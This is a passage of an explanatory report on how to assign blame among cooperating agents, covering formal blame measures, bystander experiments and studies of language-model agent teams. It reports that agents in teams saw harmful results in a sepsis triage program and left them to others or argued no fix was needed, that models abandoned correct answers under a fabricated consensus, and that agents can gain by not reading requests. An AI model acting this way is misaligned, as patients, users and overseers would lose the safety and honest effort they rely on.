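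If B and C both see the request and both refuse, either could have guaranteed the repair, so responsibility is diffuse. If the repair needed both of them and they decided separately, neither could have guaranteed it, so there is a responsibility gap. The dropped request can also leave a gap, because the relay could not be sure that anyone would help and the helpers could not act on a request they had not received.

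Having agents decide in a fixed order doesn't always help assign blame. Jiang and Naumov describe American states where a prisoner on death row is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board decides first and says no, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have saved the prisoner alone either, because the governor might have refused. Similarly, if the relay doesn't pass on a request for help, the helpers can't respond to it, but the relay couldn't have secured help alone because the helpers might have refused.

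Giving one agent the final say does help. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone, and that larger groups must in effect elect one member to decide. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that there is no gap if every course of events includes a point where one agent can settle the outcome either way and knows how to do so. These results give A a reason to name one agent as the owner of each job and to make sure that requests reach it.

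Without such an owner, better records may not show which agent is to blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. Blame can then only go to the whole group.

### Blame scores for a series of decisions

Agents that work together for months make many decisions, and a team may want to know how much each one's general way of acting has cost. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the team's inefficiency. Let J be the total reward that a team can expect, with later rewards discounted. Each agent has a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. The inefficiency is

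Δ = J(best possible policies) − J(actual policies),

and a blame score divides this loss among the agents.

One way to assign blame is by marginal contribution, meaning how much each agent could have improved the result while the others carried on as before. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents might improve, and the Banzhaf index averages it over every group the agent might join. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose their own method, average participation, which divides what each possible group could have gained among the members whose behaviour can matter, then averages the results over all groups.

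The methods differ in how much blame they assign to the relay that drops requests and to the two helpers that would have refused anyway. The table shows each agent's blame as a percentage of the total loss.

| Method | Relay | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 67 | 17 | 17 | 100 |
| Banzhaf index | 75 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Average participation | 19 | 12 | 12 | 43 |

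Marginal contribution assigns no blame in this case, because no agent could have saved the job alone. If the request arrives and both helpers refuse, it assigns too much. Either helper could have recovered the whole loss, so each gets 100 percent of the blame, for a total of 200 percent. The Banzhaf index can also assign more total blame than the loss.

The Shapley value always adds up to exactly the loss, but it can punish an agent for doing better. Suppose B owns a faulty job, and C can run a workaround that gets in the way of a proper repair. The team's payoffs are:

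| | C does nothing | C runs the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| **B ignores the fault** | 0 | 1 |
| **B repairs the fault** | 3 | 1 |

If B ignores the fault and C does nothing, the loss is 3 and C's Shapley blame is 0.5. If C runs the workaround instead, the team gains 1 and the loss falls to 2. But C's blame rises to 1 because the workaround now prevents the team from getting the best result, so an agent that wanted to avoid blame would not run it.

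Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. No method can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- the blame adds up to the loss;
- agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame;
- an agent that contributes nothing to it gets none;
- an agent never gets more blame for adopting a policy that improves the result, given what the others do.

Marginal contribution does not satisfy the first condition, and the Shapley value does not satisfy the last. Average participation satisfies weaker versions of both and never assigns more blame than the total loss, but as the table shows, it can leave more than half of the loss unassigned. If the scores will be used to reward or penalise agents, the last condition seems the most important to keep, because the others don't help if agents learn to do worse.

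All this assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy. If it has to estimate them, using its best estimate in the formula can assign an agent too much blame. This typically happened in the researchers' simulations, and it got worse as uncertainty grew. They therefore suggest a cautious rule named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator considers every set of policies that fits the evidence and gives each agent the lowest blame that any of them would assign it. An agent never gets more blame than it would if the investigator knew every policy, but the total blame assigned falls as uncertainty grows. The version based on marginal contribution assigned no blame even when uncertainty was fairly low.

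The cautious rule always excuses B for a single silence. Even an agent that never refuses would sometimes be silent, so the lowest plausible blame is zero. The researchers warn that blaming too little can have bad effects if agents face no penalty for bad behaviour.

### Taking account of what each agent observed

The 2021 scores assume that every agent can see the full state of the system. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption and ask which actions caused a particular outcome. In their model, each agent has an information state, which holds everything the agent bases its decisions on.

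In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, but would have poisoned it then if the water had still been clean. The victim survives only if both decisions change, so the simplest test of cause absurdly treats the poisoning and the later decision not to poison as a joint cause of death. Under the new definition, an action is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered story. If the water had been clean, the assassin would have had different information at the second chance, so only the first act is a cause.

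This helps with the two unwilling helpers. If they can't repair the job without details in the request, saving it would have required the relay to pass the request on and one helper to accept it. But that helper would then have known something it did not know that night. The relay's act is therefore the only cause, with a degree of 1/2, and the helpers score 0. B may well be the kind of agent that refuses, but it did not refuse anything that night. Chockler and Halpern's measure gave all three 1/2.

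Triantafyllou and colleagues also changed the measure so that an agent can't reduce its responsibility by being ready to do more harm. The assassin's willingness to try twice lowers the assassin's responsibility from 1 to 1/2 under the older measure, but leaves it at 1 under the new one.

In tests of the definitions on a team card game, Halpern's definition wrongly treated two or more actions as part of a cause in at least half of the games where the team under study took 12 actions. Correcting such mistakes changed the agents' combined responsibility scores, with the largest change ranging from 50 to 112 percent depending on the scoring method. However, the calculation requires the agents' policies and the outcome of every chance event, including whether a message was lost, which A doesn't know.

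It also relied on an exhaustive search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a faster one. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the effect of one action into the parts that pass through other agents' later actions. This suits a relay, because its failure to pass on a request affects the job only through what the helpers then don't do.

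### The duty to look

If A excuses every request that B didn't see, B can avoid blame by not reading its messages. Let k be the reward B loses by reading, and let s now be the chance that B sees the request if it reads. Suppose A punishes refusals heavily enough that B always helps when it sees a request. Reading then lowers B's reward by k + sc on average, while not reading doesn't lower it at all. Punishing refusals more heavily makes no difference, because B can avoid the punishment by not reading. Agents that care about blame for its own sake may have the same incentive. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh expected reward against the responsibility they may incur. If such an agent judges its responsibility by what it knows, it can keep that responsibility low by not reading its messages.

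A could instead impose a penalty F for every silence, whatever the reason. If B doesn't read, it pays F. If it reads and helps when it can, it pays k for reading, c with probability s, and F with probability 1 − s. Reading is worthwhile if

k + sc + (1 − s)F ≤ F,

which simplifies to

F ≥ c + k/s.

With c = 1, k = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the penalty has to be at least 1.11 for B to look for requests. If the penalty is between 1 and 1.11, B will help with any request it happens to see but won't look for them. At 1.11, an honest agent that reads everything is still penalized an average of 0.11 per request for messages it could not have seen.

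This assumes that a request is always waiting. If a request is waiting with probability q each time B checks, the minimum penalty rises to c + k/(qs). When one check in ten finds a request, the minimum is 2.11. In the helping game, B loses an average of 2.7 when A withholds help once, so A can impose even this penalty.

If A can find out whether B read its messages, A can avoid punishing the honest agent. A punishes refusals as before, adds a penalty for not reading, and excuses B if B read its messages and found no request. If a request is always waiting, the penalty for not reading has to be at least k + sc, which is 1.0 in the example.

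There should also be a limit to how often B has to look. A check is worth making only if the average gain for the two agents together, qs(b − c), is at least as large as the loss from checking, k. With b = 3, this means at least one check in 18 has to find a request.

Chockler and Halpern's definition can include such a duty if A replaces what B believed with what B should have believed. They describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, the doctor's blame is zero. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The doctor's blame is high when judged by what the doctor would then have known. Similarly, A can ask what B would have believed if B had read its inbox. B's blame rises from 0.02 to 1 if the request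 was there, but stays at 0.02 if the request never arrived, because B would have learned nothing by reading.

### Evidence on deliberate ignorance

Some people avoid information that would oblige them to be generous. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had students choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the students knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 choice was also better for the stranger. They could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent did not click, and when the payoffs were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten students chose the equal split.

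The groups were small, but later work supports the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40 percent avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when people were simply told. The students avoided looking even when it was free, so for people at least, k can include the discomfort of knowing. A software agent will only behave this way if its training or instructions reward it.

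Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance of this kind is a separate fault. In *Culpable Ignorance*, Smith (1983) distinguishes the earlier act that leaves someone ignorant from the later wrong they do without realising it. If two agents don't check their inboxes and only one of them had a request waiting, they made the same choice, and it is not obvious that one deserves more blame. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, Rosen (2004) argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. Because this is hard to establish, he concludes that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. Sher (2009) disagrees in *Who Knew?*, since most people would blame someone who forgets a dog in a hot car, even if that person never knowingly did anything wrong.

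Designers of software agents can avoid much of this dispute by explicitly telling each agent to check its messages at set times. An agent that understands the instruction and skips a check has knowingly broken a rule, which is grounds for blame even on Rosen's view.

### Outcomes, negligence and knowing refusal

A can therefore blame B for the outcome regardless of what B knew, blame B for negligence if B should have checked for a request, or blame B only if B knew about the request and refused to help.

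The best argument for blaming outcomes is that it rewards B for improving its own chance of seeing requests, which B may be able to do in ways that A can't observe, such as repairing a faulty inbox. If B loses 2.7 when it is silent and 1 when it helps, raising s, its chance of seeing a request, from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces B's expected loss by about 0.15 per request. Neither of the other standards rewards that effort unless A knows to ask for it. Outcome blame also needs no investigation, but it treats an agent that did everything right and still missed a request as a wrongdoer.

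If agents are blamed only for knowingly refusing to help, an agent that missed the request is never blamed. This standard works best where messages go straight into an agent's prompt, as in *CooperBench*, because the agent can't escape blame by avoiding them. Where agents open their own inboxes, the standard rewards them for leaving requests unread.

Negligence is the better standard for agents that may not have seen the request, provided that A can check whether they looked at their messages and everyone knows how often they should. Under this standard, A blames an agent that avoids its messages but not one whose message was lost. Without a record of what B read, A can't apply the standard and has to either penalise silence or excuse it.

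If A is a language model, it may not apply any of these standards reliably. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 32 models with those of two psychology experts on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts' rating on a four-level scale 58 percent of the time. The researchers also altered five smaller models' internal representations of whether an agent had foreseen the outcome. In the Qwen models, this shifted judgements of responsibility in the expected direction, but not judgements of blame. The study's label for foresight covers both agents that knew and agents that should have known, so the results can't show whether the models distinguish refusing to help from failing to look.

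## When several agents could have helped

Suppose A posts its request on a channel that several agents read, and any one of them could repair the job. The broken job holds up everyone's work, so they all gain if one of them repairs it, but only that agent has to spend effort on it. Each agent would rather leave it to another, and if they all do, the job stays broken. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

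### The volunteer's dilemma

Let n be the number of agents that could help. If at least one helps, all n agents gain b, and each helper loses c. A helper therefore gets b − c for certain, while an agent that stays inactive gets b if someone else helps and nothing otherwise. In a single round of the helping game, an agent always does better by refusing. Here, however, an agent that expects nobody else to act should help, because with b = 3 and c = 1 it gets 2 by helping and 0 by waiting.

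There are n equilibria in which one agent always helps and the rest never do. These waste no effort, but agents that are all alike and can't confer have no way to settle on one of them. The usual prediction for such agents is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each stays inactive with the same probability q. An agent will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it, so

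b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)).

The term q^(n−1) is the chance that none of the other n − 1 agents helps. Solving for q gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)),

which agrees with the formula that Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) use in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*. The chance that nobody helps is q^n. With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are:

| Agents that could help | Chance that each stays inactive | Chance that nobody helps |
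|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |

The more potential helpers there are, the less likely it is that anyone helps. As their number, n, grows, the chance that nobody helps rises toward c/b, or one third. Each potential helper expects a payoff of b − c = 2 whatever the size of the group, which is the same as it would get by doing the job alone.

### When some agents miss the request

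Now let each agent see the request with probability s, independently of the others, and let h be the chance that an agent helps if it sees the request. Each agent then helps with overall probability sh. An agent that has seen the request is indifferent between helping and waiting when (1 − sh)^(n−1) = c/b, which means

h = [1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))] / s.

If s falls, agents that see the request help more often because they know that others may have missed it. When s falls from 1 to 0.9, h rises from 67 to 74 percent with two agents and from 24 to 27 percent with five. This exactly makes up for the missed requests, so the chance that nobody helps stays at 11 percent with two agents and 25 percent with five.

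The compensation stops when h reaches 1, which happens when s falls to 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). That threshold is 67 percent for two agents and 24 percent for five. Below it, every agent that sees the request helps, and the chance that nobody helps is (1 − s)^n. If s is 50 percent, for example, two agents leave the job broken 25 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, while five agents do no worse than before.

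As long as s is above the threshold, whoever maintains the channel cannot get more jobs repaired by delivering more of the requests, because agents then help less often.

The result depends on agents knowing s. If five agents assume that every request gets through when 10 percent go missing, they don't compensate, and nobody helps 30 percent of the time. The result also depends on agents missing requests independently. If instead the whole channel is down 10 percent of the time, an agent that sees a request knows that all the others saw it too, so it has no reason to help more often. With five agents, the chance that nobody helps rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.253, or about 33 percent.

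### How little one silence shows

If B is one of five agents that could have helped, A learns very little from B's silence. An ordinary agent stays inactive 76 percent of the time, and a constant refuser always does. Suppose again that 10 percent of agents are constant refusers. After one silence, the chance that B is one of them rises from 10 to only about 13 percent, compared with 48.5 percent when B was the only agent asked. Two independent silences were enough to raise it to about 89 percent in that case. With five potential helpers, A would need 16 independent silences to reach the same level.

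At the same time, B probably did see the request. An ordinary agent misses it 10 percent of the time and is inactive 76 percent of the time, so about 87 percent of its silences are refusals. For a single potential helper with a refusal rate of 2 percent, 15 percent of silences were refusals. So A can be fairly sure that B chose not to help and still have almost no reason to think worse of B than of any other agent in the group.

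Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, B's blame for that choice is the probability B assigned to nobody else helping. In the symmetric equilibrium this is always c/b, or one third, so B is as much to blame in a group of fifty as in a pair.

A can avoid most of this by naming one agent. If A asks B in front of the others and everyone expects B to do the repair, the others have no reason to act, and B gets 2 by helping and 0 by refusing. The repair then goes undone only if B misses the request, which happens 10 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when five agents each wait for the others. Naming one agent is better as long as s is above about 75 percent. It also makes silence informative again, because an ordinary agent that everyone relies on is rarely silent.

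### Experiments with human bystanders

Psychologists began to study this problem after the New York Times reported in March 1964 that 38 people in Queens had watched a man attack and kill Kitty Genovese over half an hour, and that none had called the police. In an excerpt from his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Steven Pinker lists the newspaper's later corrections. Six people witnessed parts of the attack, and some of them took the screams for a quarrel. Two people did call the police, and a neighbour held Genovese until an ambulance came. The newspaper had originally treated dozens of people who saw nothing, or did not understand what they heard, as if they had refused to help.

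Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether the number of bystanders matters when everyone does hear the call. They put each of 72 students alone in a room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recorded. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later seemed to have one and begged for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

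| Others the student believed were listening | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but 38 percent of those who believed that four others were listening never did. Those students still seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still undecided when time ran out, rather than having decided not to help. If an agent were undecided in the same way, A would see only silence, even though the agent had seen the request and had not, strictly speaking, refused it.

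The victim's chance of getting help in time was about the same for all three group sizes. The chance that at least one person acts in time is 85 percent with one bystander, 86 percent with two who each have a 62 percent chance of acting, and 84 percent (1 − 0.69⁵) with five who each have a 31 percent chance. The larger group mainly delayed help. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, single bystanders had a 50 percent chance of having helped, and Darley and Latané calculated that the chance for a group of five would have been zero.

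Later experiments with money show the same contrast between individuals and groups. Przepiorka and Diekmann had 252 students play a game in which one player could steal from the others, and any one victim could pay to recover everybody's money. Paying cost half of what each victim could recover, so each victim's predicted chance of paying was 50 percent with two victims and 16 percent with five. The actual rates were 47 and 24 percent. Because students in larger groups paid more often than predicted, the chance that at least one of them would pay did not drop significantly.

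According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments on the volunteer's dilemma support the prediction that each player is less likely to help in a larger group, but usually not the prediction that larger groups fail more often. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (2019), Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues found that people gave less often when others could also give, but recipients ended up with more. The formula's 25 percent failure rate for five agents may therefore be too high for people. The lesson about blame still holds because it depends on how often each individual does nothing.

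Przepiorka and Diekmann also ran a version in which one victim paid 25 units to act and the others paid 35. Players gradually learned to leave the job to the person with the lower cost. In the last five of the 15 rounds without a fine for the thief, that player acted 90 percent of the time with two victims and 84 percent with five. A cost difference that everybody could see was enough for players to rely on one helper without appointing anyone, so an agent that already has the right files open may become the expected helper in the same way.

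### What helpers know about each other

The volunteer's dilemma assumes common knowledge of the request. If B thinks that nobody else has seen it, B can't rely on anyone else to help. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas et al., 2016) tested whether people take this into account. *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes the design. More than 2,000 people recruited online imagined running market stalls in groups of two or five and earning a dollar a day. On some days the market's manager needed one merchant to run an errand, which cost that merchant half a day's earnings. If nobody went, everyone lost the whole dollar.

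The researchers varied how the merchants heard about the errand. A loudspeaker announcement made it common knowledge. Otherwise a messenger told the participant privately, and also described what the other merchants knew. Pinker, who worked on the study, reports that willingness to help went up and down as the levels of knowledge increased:

| What the participant knew | Usual response |
|---|---|
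| Only I know about the errand | Help |
| The other merchant knows, but doesn't know that I do | Leave it |
| The other merchant knows that I know, but doesn't know that I am aware of this | Help |
| One level further | Leave it |
| Everyone heard the loudspeaker | In between |

In the second row, the other merchant believes that nobody else can help, so the participant can safely leave the errand to them. In the third row, the other merchant can safely leave it to the participant, so the participant has to go. Participants in larger groups helped less when everyone had heard the loudspeaker, but group size made little or no difference when knowledge was private. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to come less from the number of possible helpers than from what each one expects the others to do.

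When requests sometimes go missing, agents end up with this uneven knowledge by accident. Suppose A writes to B and C together, and a minute later B sees C reply to an unrelated message. B can infer that C has probably seen the request, but C doesn't know whether B has. B is then like the merchant who can leave the errand to someone else. If C draws the same conclusion about B from something B wrote, both will wait.

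The headphone experiment by Siposova and colleagues at first seems to show the opposite, because under common knowledge more children helped, and those who did helped sooner, after 26 seconds on average instead of 34. The researchers combined whether and when children helped, and estimated that common knowledge roughly doubled the rate of helping. With only 100 children, though, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.09 to 4.09 times.

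The two results are compatible because different people shared the common knowledge in each study. In the headphone study, where there was no other helper, the child shared it with the person who needed help, which took away the child's excuse. In the market game, the possible helpers shared it with each other, so each had someone else to rely on. A should therefore make sure B knows that A knows B has the request, without giving B reason to think C will deal with it.

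Jarrett quotes the researchers' suggestion that people who ask for help by e-mail can use CC and BCC to control what each recipient knows about the others. A could write to five agents separately, so that each believes it is the only one asked. If s is 0.9, the chance that they all miss the request is one in 100,000, but four or five agents will usually do the same repair. They will discover this afterwards and have reason to doubt, next time, that they are the only ones asked. Public announcements have the opposite effect, because people treat them as common knowledge almost automatically, as De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) found in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*.

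Seven more children had to leave the headphone study because, before the adult asked for anything, they told her or otherwise made it clear that they could hear her. They did this even though letting her think they couldn't hear would have given them an excuse for staying silent.

### Language-model agents alone and in teams

Studies that repeat classic bystander experiments with language models have produced mixed results. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reran Darley and Latané's experiment with several kinds of simulated participant. One kind took responsibility almost every time, whatever the size of the group. In another kind, the share that took responsibility fell from 100 to 62 to 38 percent as the group grew, much as it had among the students in the original experiment. That experiment is widely taught in psychology courses, so a model may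 be reproducing a result from its training data.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine models make public promises before playing a volunteer's dilemma. In groups of three to ten agents, they broke between 35 and 41 percent of their promises, with no trend as the groups grew. A broken promise can be good for everyone in this game, as when an agent helps after saying it wouldn't, so the figure does not measure how often the models failed to help. But it does suggest that A should rely less on a promise than on a record of actual help.

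Tests of agents doing real work are more informative. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders shared files but could not message each other. All the agents had the same goal, so unlike players in the volunteer's dilemma, none had a selfish reason to leave work to the others.

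For the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers scored the program's safety by the share of sepsis cases it caught.

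Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

For the second task, the agents wrote a program to choose 50 news articles to recommend. The instructions asked for many views and little misinformation, but the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A user could not have predicted how well a team would do on one task from the model's general ability or its results on the other task.

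To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts. For each run, it recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any saw harmful results, and whether any tried to correct them. It had to support every "yes" with a quotation. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, an agent in the team noticed harmful results in 27 percent of sepsis runs and 7 percent of recommender runs. When agents noticed harm, some said that another agent should fix it, some argued that it needed no fixing, and some finished their own part without comment.

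These failures resemble the two causes of silence. A coder that never runs the complete program can't know that the program sends sick patients home, just as B can't know about a request it missed. A coder that sees the problem but leaves it alone because the fault is in another coder's module is closer to a refuser, though it may also be following its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that agents cause other problems when they change each other's code whenever they disagree with it.

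The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the safety gap these behaviours explain. They measured the gap between single agents and teams, then checked how much of it remained when they compared runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repair. The table gives the results for 1,054 sepsis runs, which also include the teams with special arrangements.

| Behaviours held equal | Single agents' lead over teams, in percentage points |
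|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Testing | 18 |
| Testing and discovery | 17 |
| Testing, discovery and attempted repair | 4 |

Together the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap, and the remaining 4 points are not statistically significant. The gap narrows most at the attempted repair step, which suggests that failing to act mattered more than failing to look. But the steps can't fully separate the two, because an agent can only repair a harm that somebody has discovered. They also don't prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to single agents or teams but could not randomly assign the agents' behaviour.

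The explanation is much weaker for the recommender. Single agents scored 12 points higher than teams on safety, and the three behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of that gap, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. The behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Teams on this task still checked less and left more to others, but something else must account for most of the gap.

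### Peer pressure is a different problem

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) uses the term "bystander effect" for something that has little to do with unclaimed work. Shehata and Li gave a model a problem and told it that up to five other models, acting as auditors, supported a particular answer, which was always wrong. The auditors did not exist, and no agents exchanged messages.

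Across 22,500 trials, two of the three models often gave in, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never did. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 percent on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and from 100 to 23 percent on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. In one condition, 68 percent of the written reasoning was sound but only 23 percent of the final answers were correct, so the model often worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one.

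Shehata and Li say their design can't separate diffusion of responsibility from conformity, but the results look more like conformity. The model had its own task, which nobody else could do for it. It went wrong because it accepted what the others supposedly believed, whereas Darley and Latané's students had no idea what the others were doing. The effect also hardly grew with the number of auditors. On the third set of problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 9 percent with two auditors and 8 percent with five.

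The results for Sonnet 4.6 support treating these as separate problems. The model resisted every false consensus in Shehata and Li's trials, yet on the recommender task its teams scored about 14 points below a single agent. An agent can stick to a correct answer under pressure and still leave a fault alone because it belongs to someone else. A therefore can't use a test of peer pressure to predict whether B will answer a request that others could also answer.

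### Which assignments of responsibility worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make their teams as safe as single agents. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, but this did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling coders to report concerns to the manager, or having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

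Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. In another arrangement, the manager first wrote a document of safety requirements and gave it to every coder. The table shows how many percentage points some of these changes added to an ordinary team's safety score on the sepsis task.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
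|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 54 | 16 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety lead | 79 | 23 | 38 | 16 | −1 |
| Safety lead and document | 84 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 11 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 59 | 36 | 35 | 1 | 5 |

Teams reliably came within the range of single agents only when they had both a lead and a document. The researchers defined that range to include single agents given an extra reminder about safety. Changes in testing, discovery and repair explain 76 percent of the lead's effect but only 6 percent of the document's, so the two seem to work differently. The document probably made coders more cautious within their own modules without making them look beyond them.

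Appointing a safety lead helped much less on the recommender task. It raised the score by only 1.5 points on average, compared with 5 for the document, 8.5 for the two together and 12 for using a single agent. This fits the mediation analysis, since diffusion of responsibility hardly explains the gap and so giving one agent responsibility can't do much to close it.

In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing a car plant's waste to getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of delegation raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent, and also adding a safety document raised them further. A Claude model assigned the scores. Opus 4.7 also showed some gap between teams and single agents, but the other models showed less. All the teams in the study ran on Claude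 models, so the results may not carry over to other companies' models or to teams that mix them.

Naumov and Tao also recommend giving one agent the final say, but they start from the formal problem of several agents that could each have prevented an outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this analysis does not predict their own result, which concerns agents that would have acted if they had been alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, naming a helper works because the others can no longer benefit from waiting. These three different arguments support the same advice, which makes it more convincing than any one of them would alone.

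A named owner also makes it easier for A to assign blame. A safety lead that never tests the finished system has neglected a duty, whereas a coder whose instructions covered one module has not, unless it noticed the fault and said nothing. The disadvantage is that the other agents stop watching. If the owner misses a request, four colleagues may have seen it and left it alone, each reasonably assuming that the owner was dealing with it.

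## Retaliation and forgiveness between two agents

When B is the only agent that could have helped, A still has to decide how to treat B's next request, usually without knowing whether B refused A's last one. The simplest rule is tit for tat, which is to help first and then copy what the other agent did in the previous round. It became famous around 1980, when it won computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that the result depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly, which matters more here.

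### A retaliation spiral, round by round

Suppose A and B both use tit for tat, and each asks the other for help at the same time in every round. In round 2, B misses A's request.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps | Helps | Both start by helping |
| 2 | Helps | Silent | B misses A's request |
| 3 | Refuses | Helps | A copies B's silence |
| 4 | Helps | Refuses | B copies A's refusal |
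| 5 | Refuses | Helps | A copies B's refusal |
| 6 | Silent | Refuses | A would have helped, but misses B's request |
| 7 | Refuses | Refuses | Each copies the other's silence |
| 8 onwards | Refuses | Refuses | Neither has any help to copy |

B's records show that A started the quarrel in round 3, and A's records show that B started it in round 2. While they take turns refusing, each gets 3 in one round and −1 in the next, an average of 1 instead of 2. The second missed request ends help for good. If the probability s of seeing a request is 0.9, help ends after about 15 rounds on average.

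If the agents take turns asking for help, as when A wrote at midnight and B wrote the next afternoon, a single missed request is enough to end their cooperation permanently, because A refuses B's next request, B then refuses A's next one, and so on.

Let w be an agent's willingness, the chance that it would help in a given round if it saw a request. Under tit for tat, A is willing only if B was willing one round earlier and saw A's request. So w is multiplied each round by s, the chance that a request is seen, and equals s^t after t rounds. With s = 0.9, w falls to about 35 percent after ten rounds and 12 percent after twenty, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

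### Why missed requests do more damage than ordinary noise

In most models of noise, an error can turn any move into its opposite. If this happens with probability ε, willingness changes from w to (1 − ε)w + ε(1 − w) each round and settles at one half, however small ε is. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the payoff for two tit-for-tat players as the average of the game's four outcomes. In the helping game that is (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1, half the payoff from steady cooperation.

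Cooperation survives at this level because some errors restore it. An agent that means to refuse sometimes helps by accident, and tit for tat copies that help just as it copies a refusal. A missed request can make a willing agent look as if it refused, but it can't make an agent help when it has decided to refuse. If missed requests are the only errors, two agents that are both refusing will therefore keep refusing.

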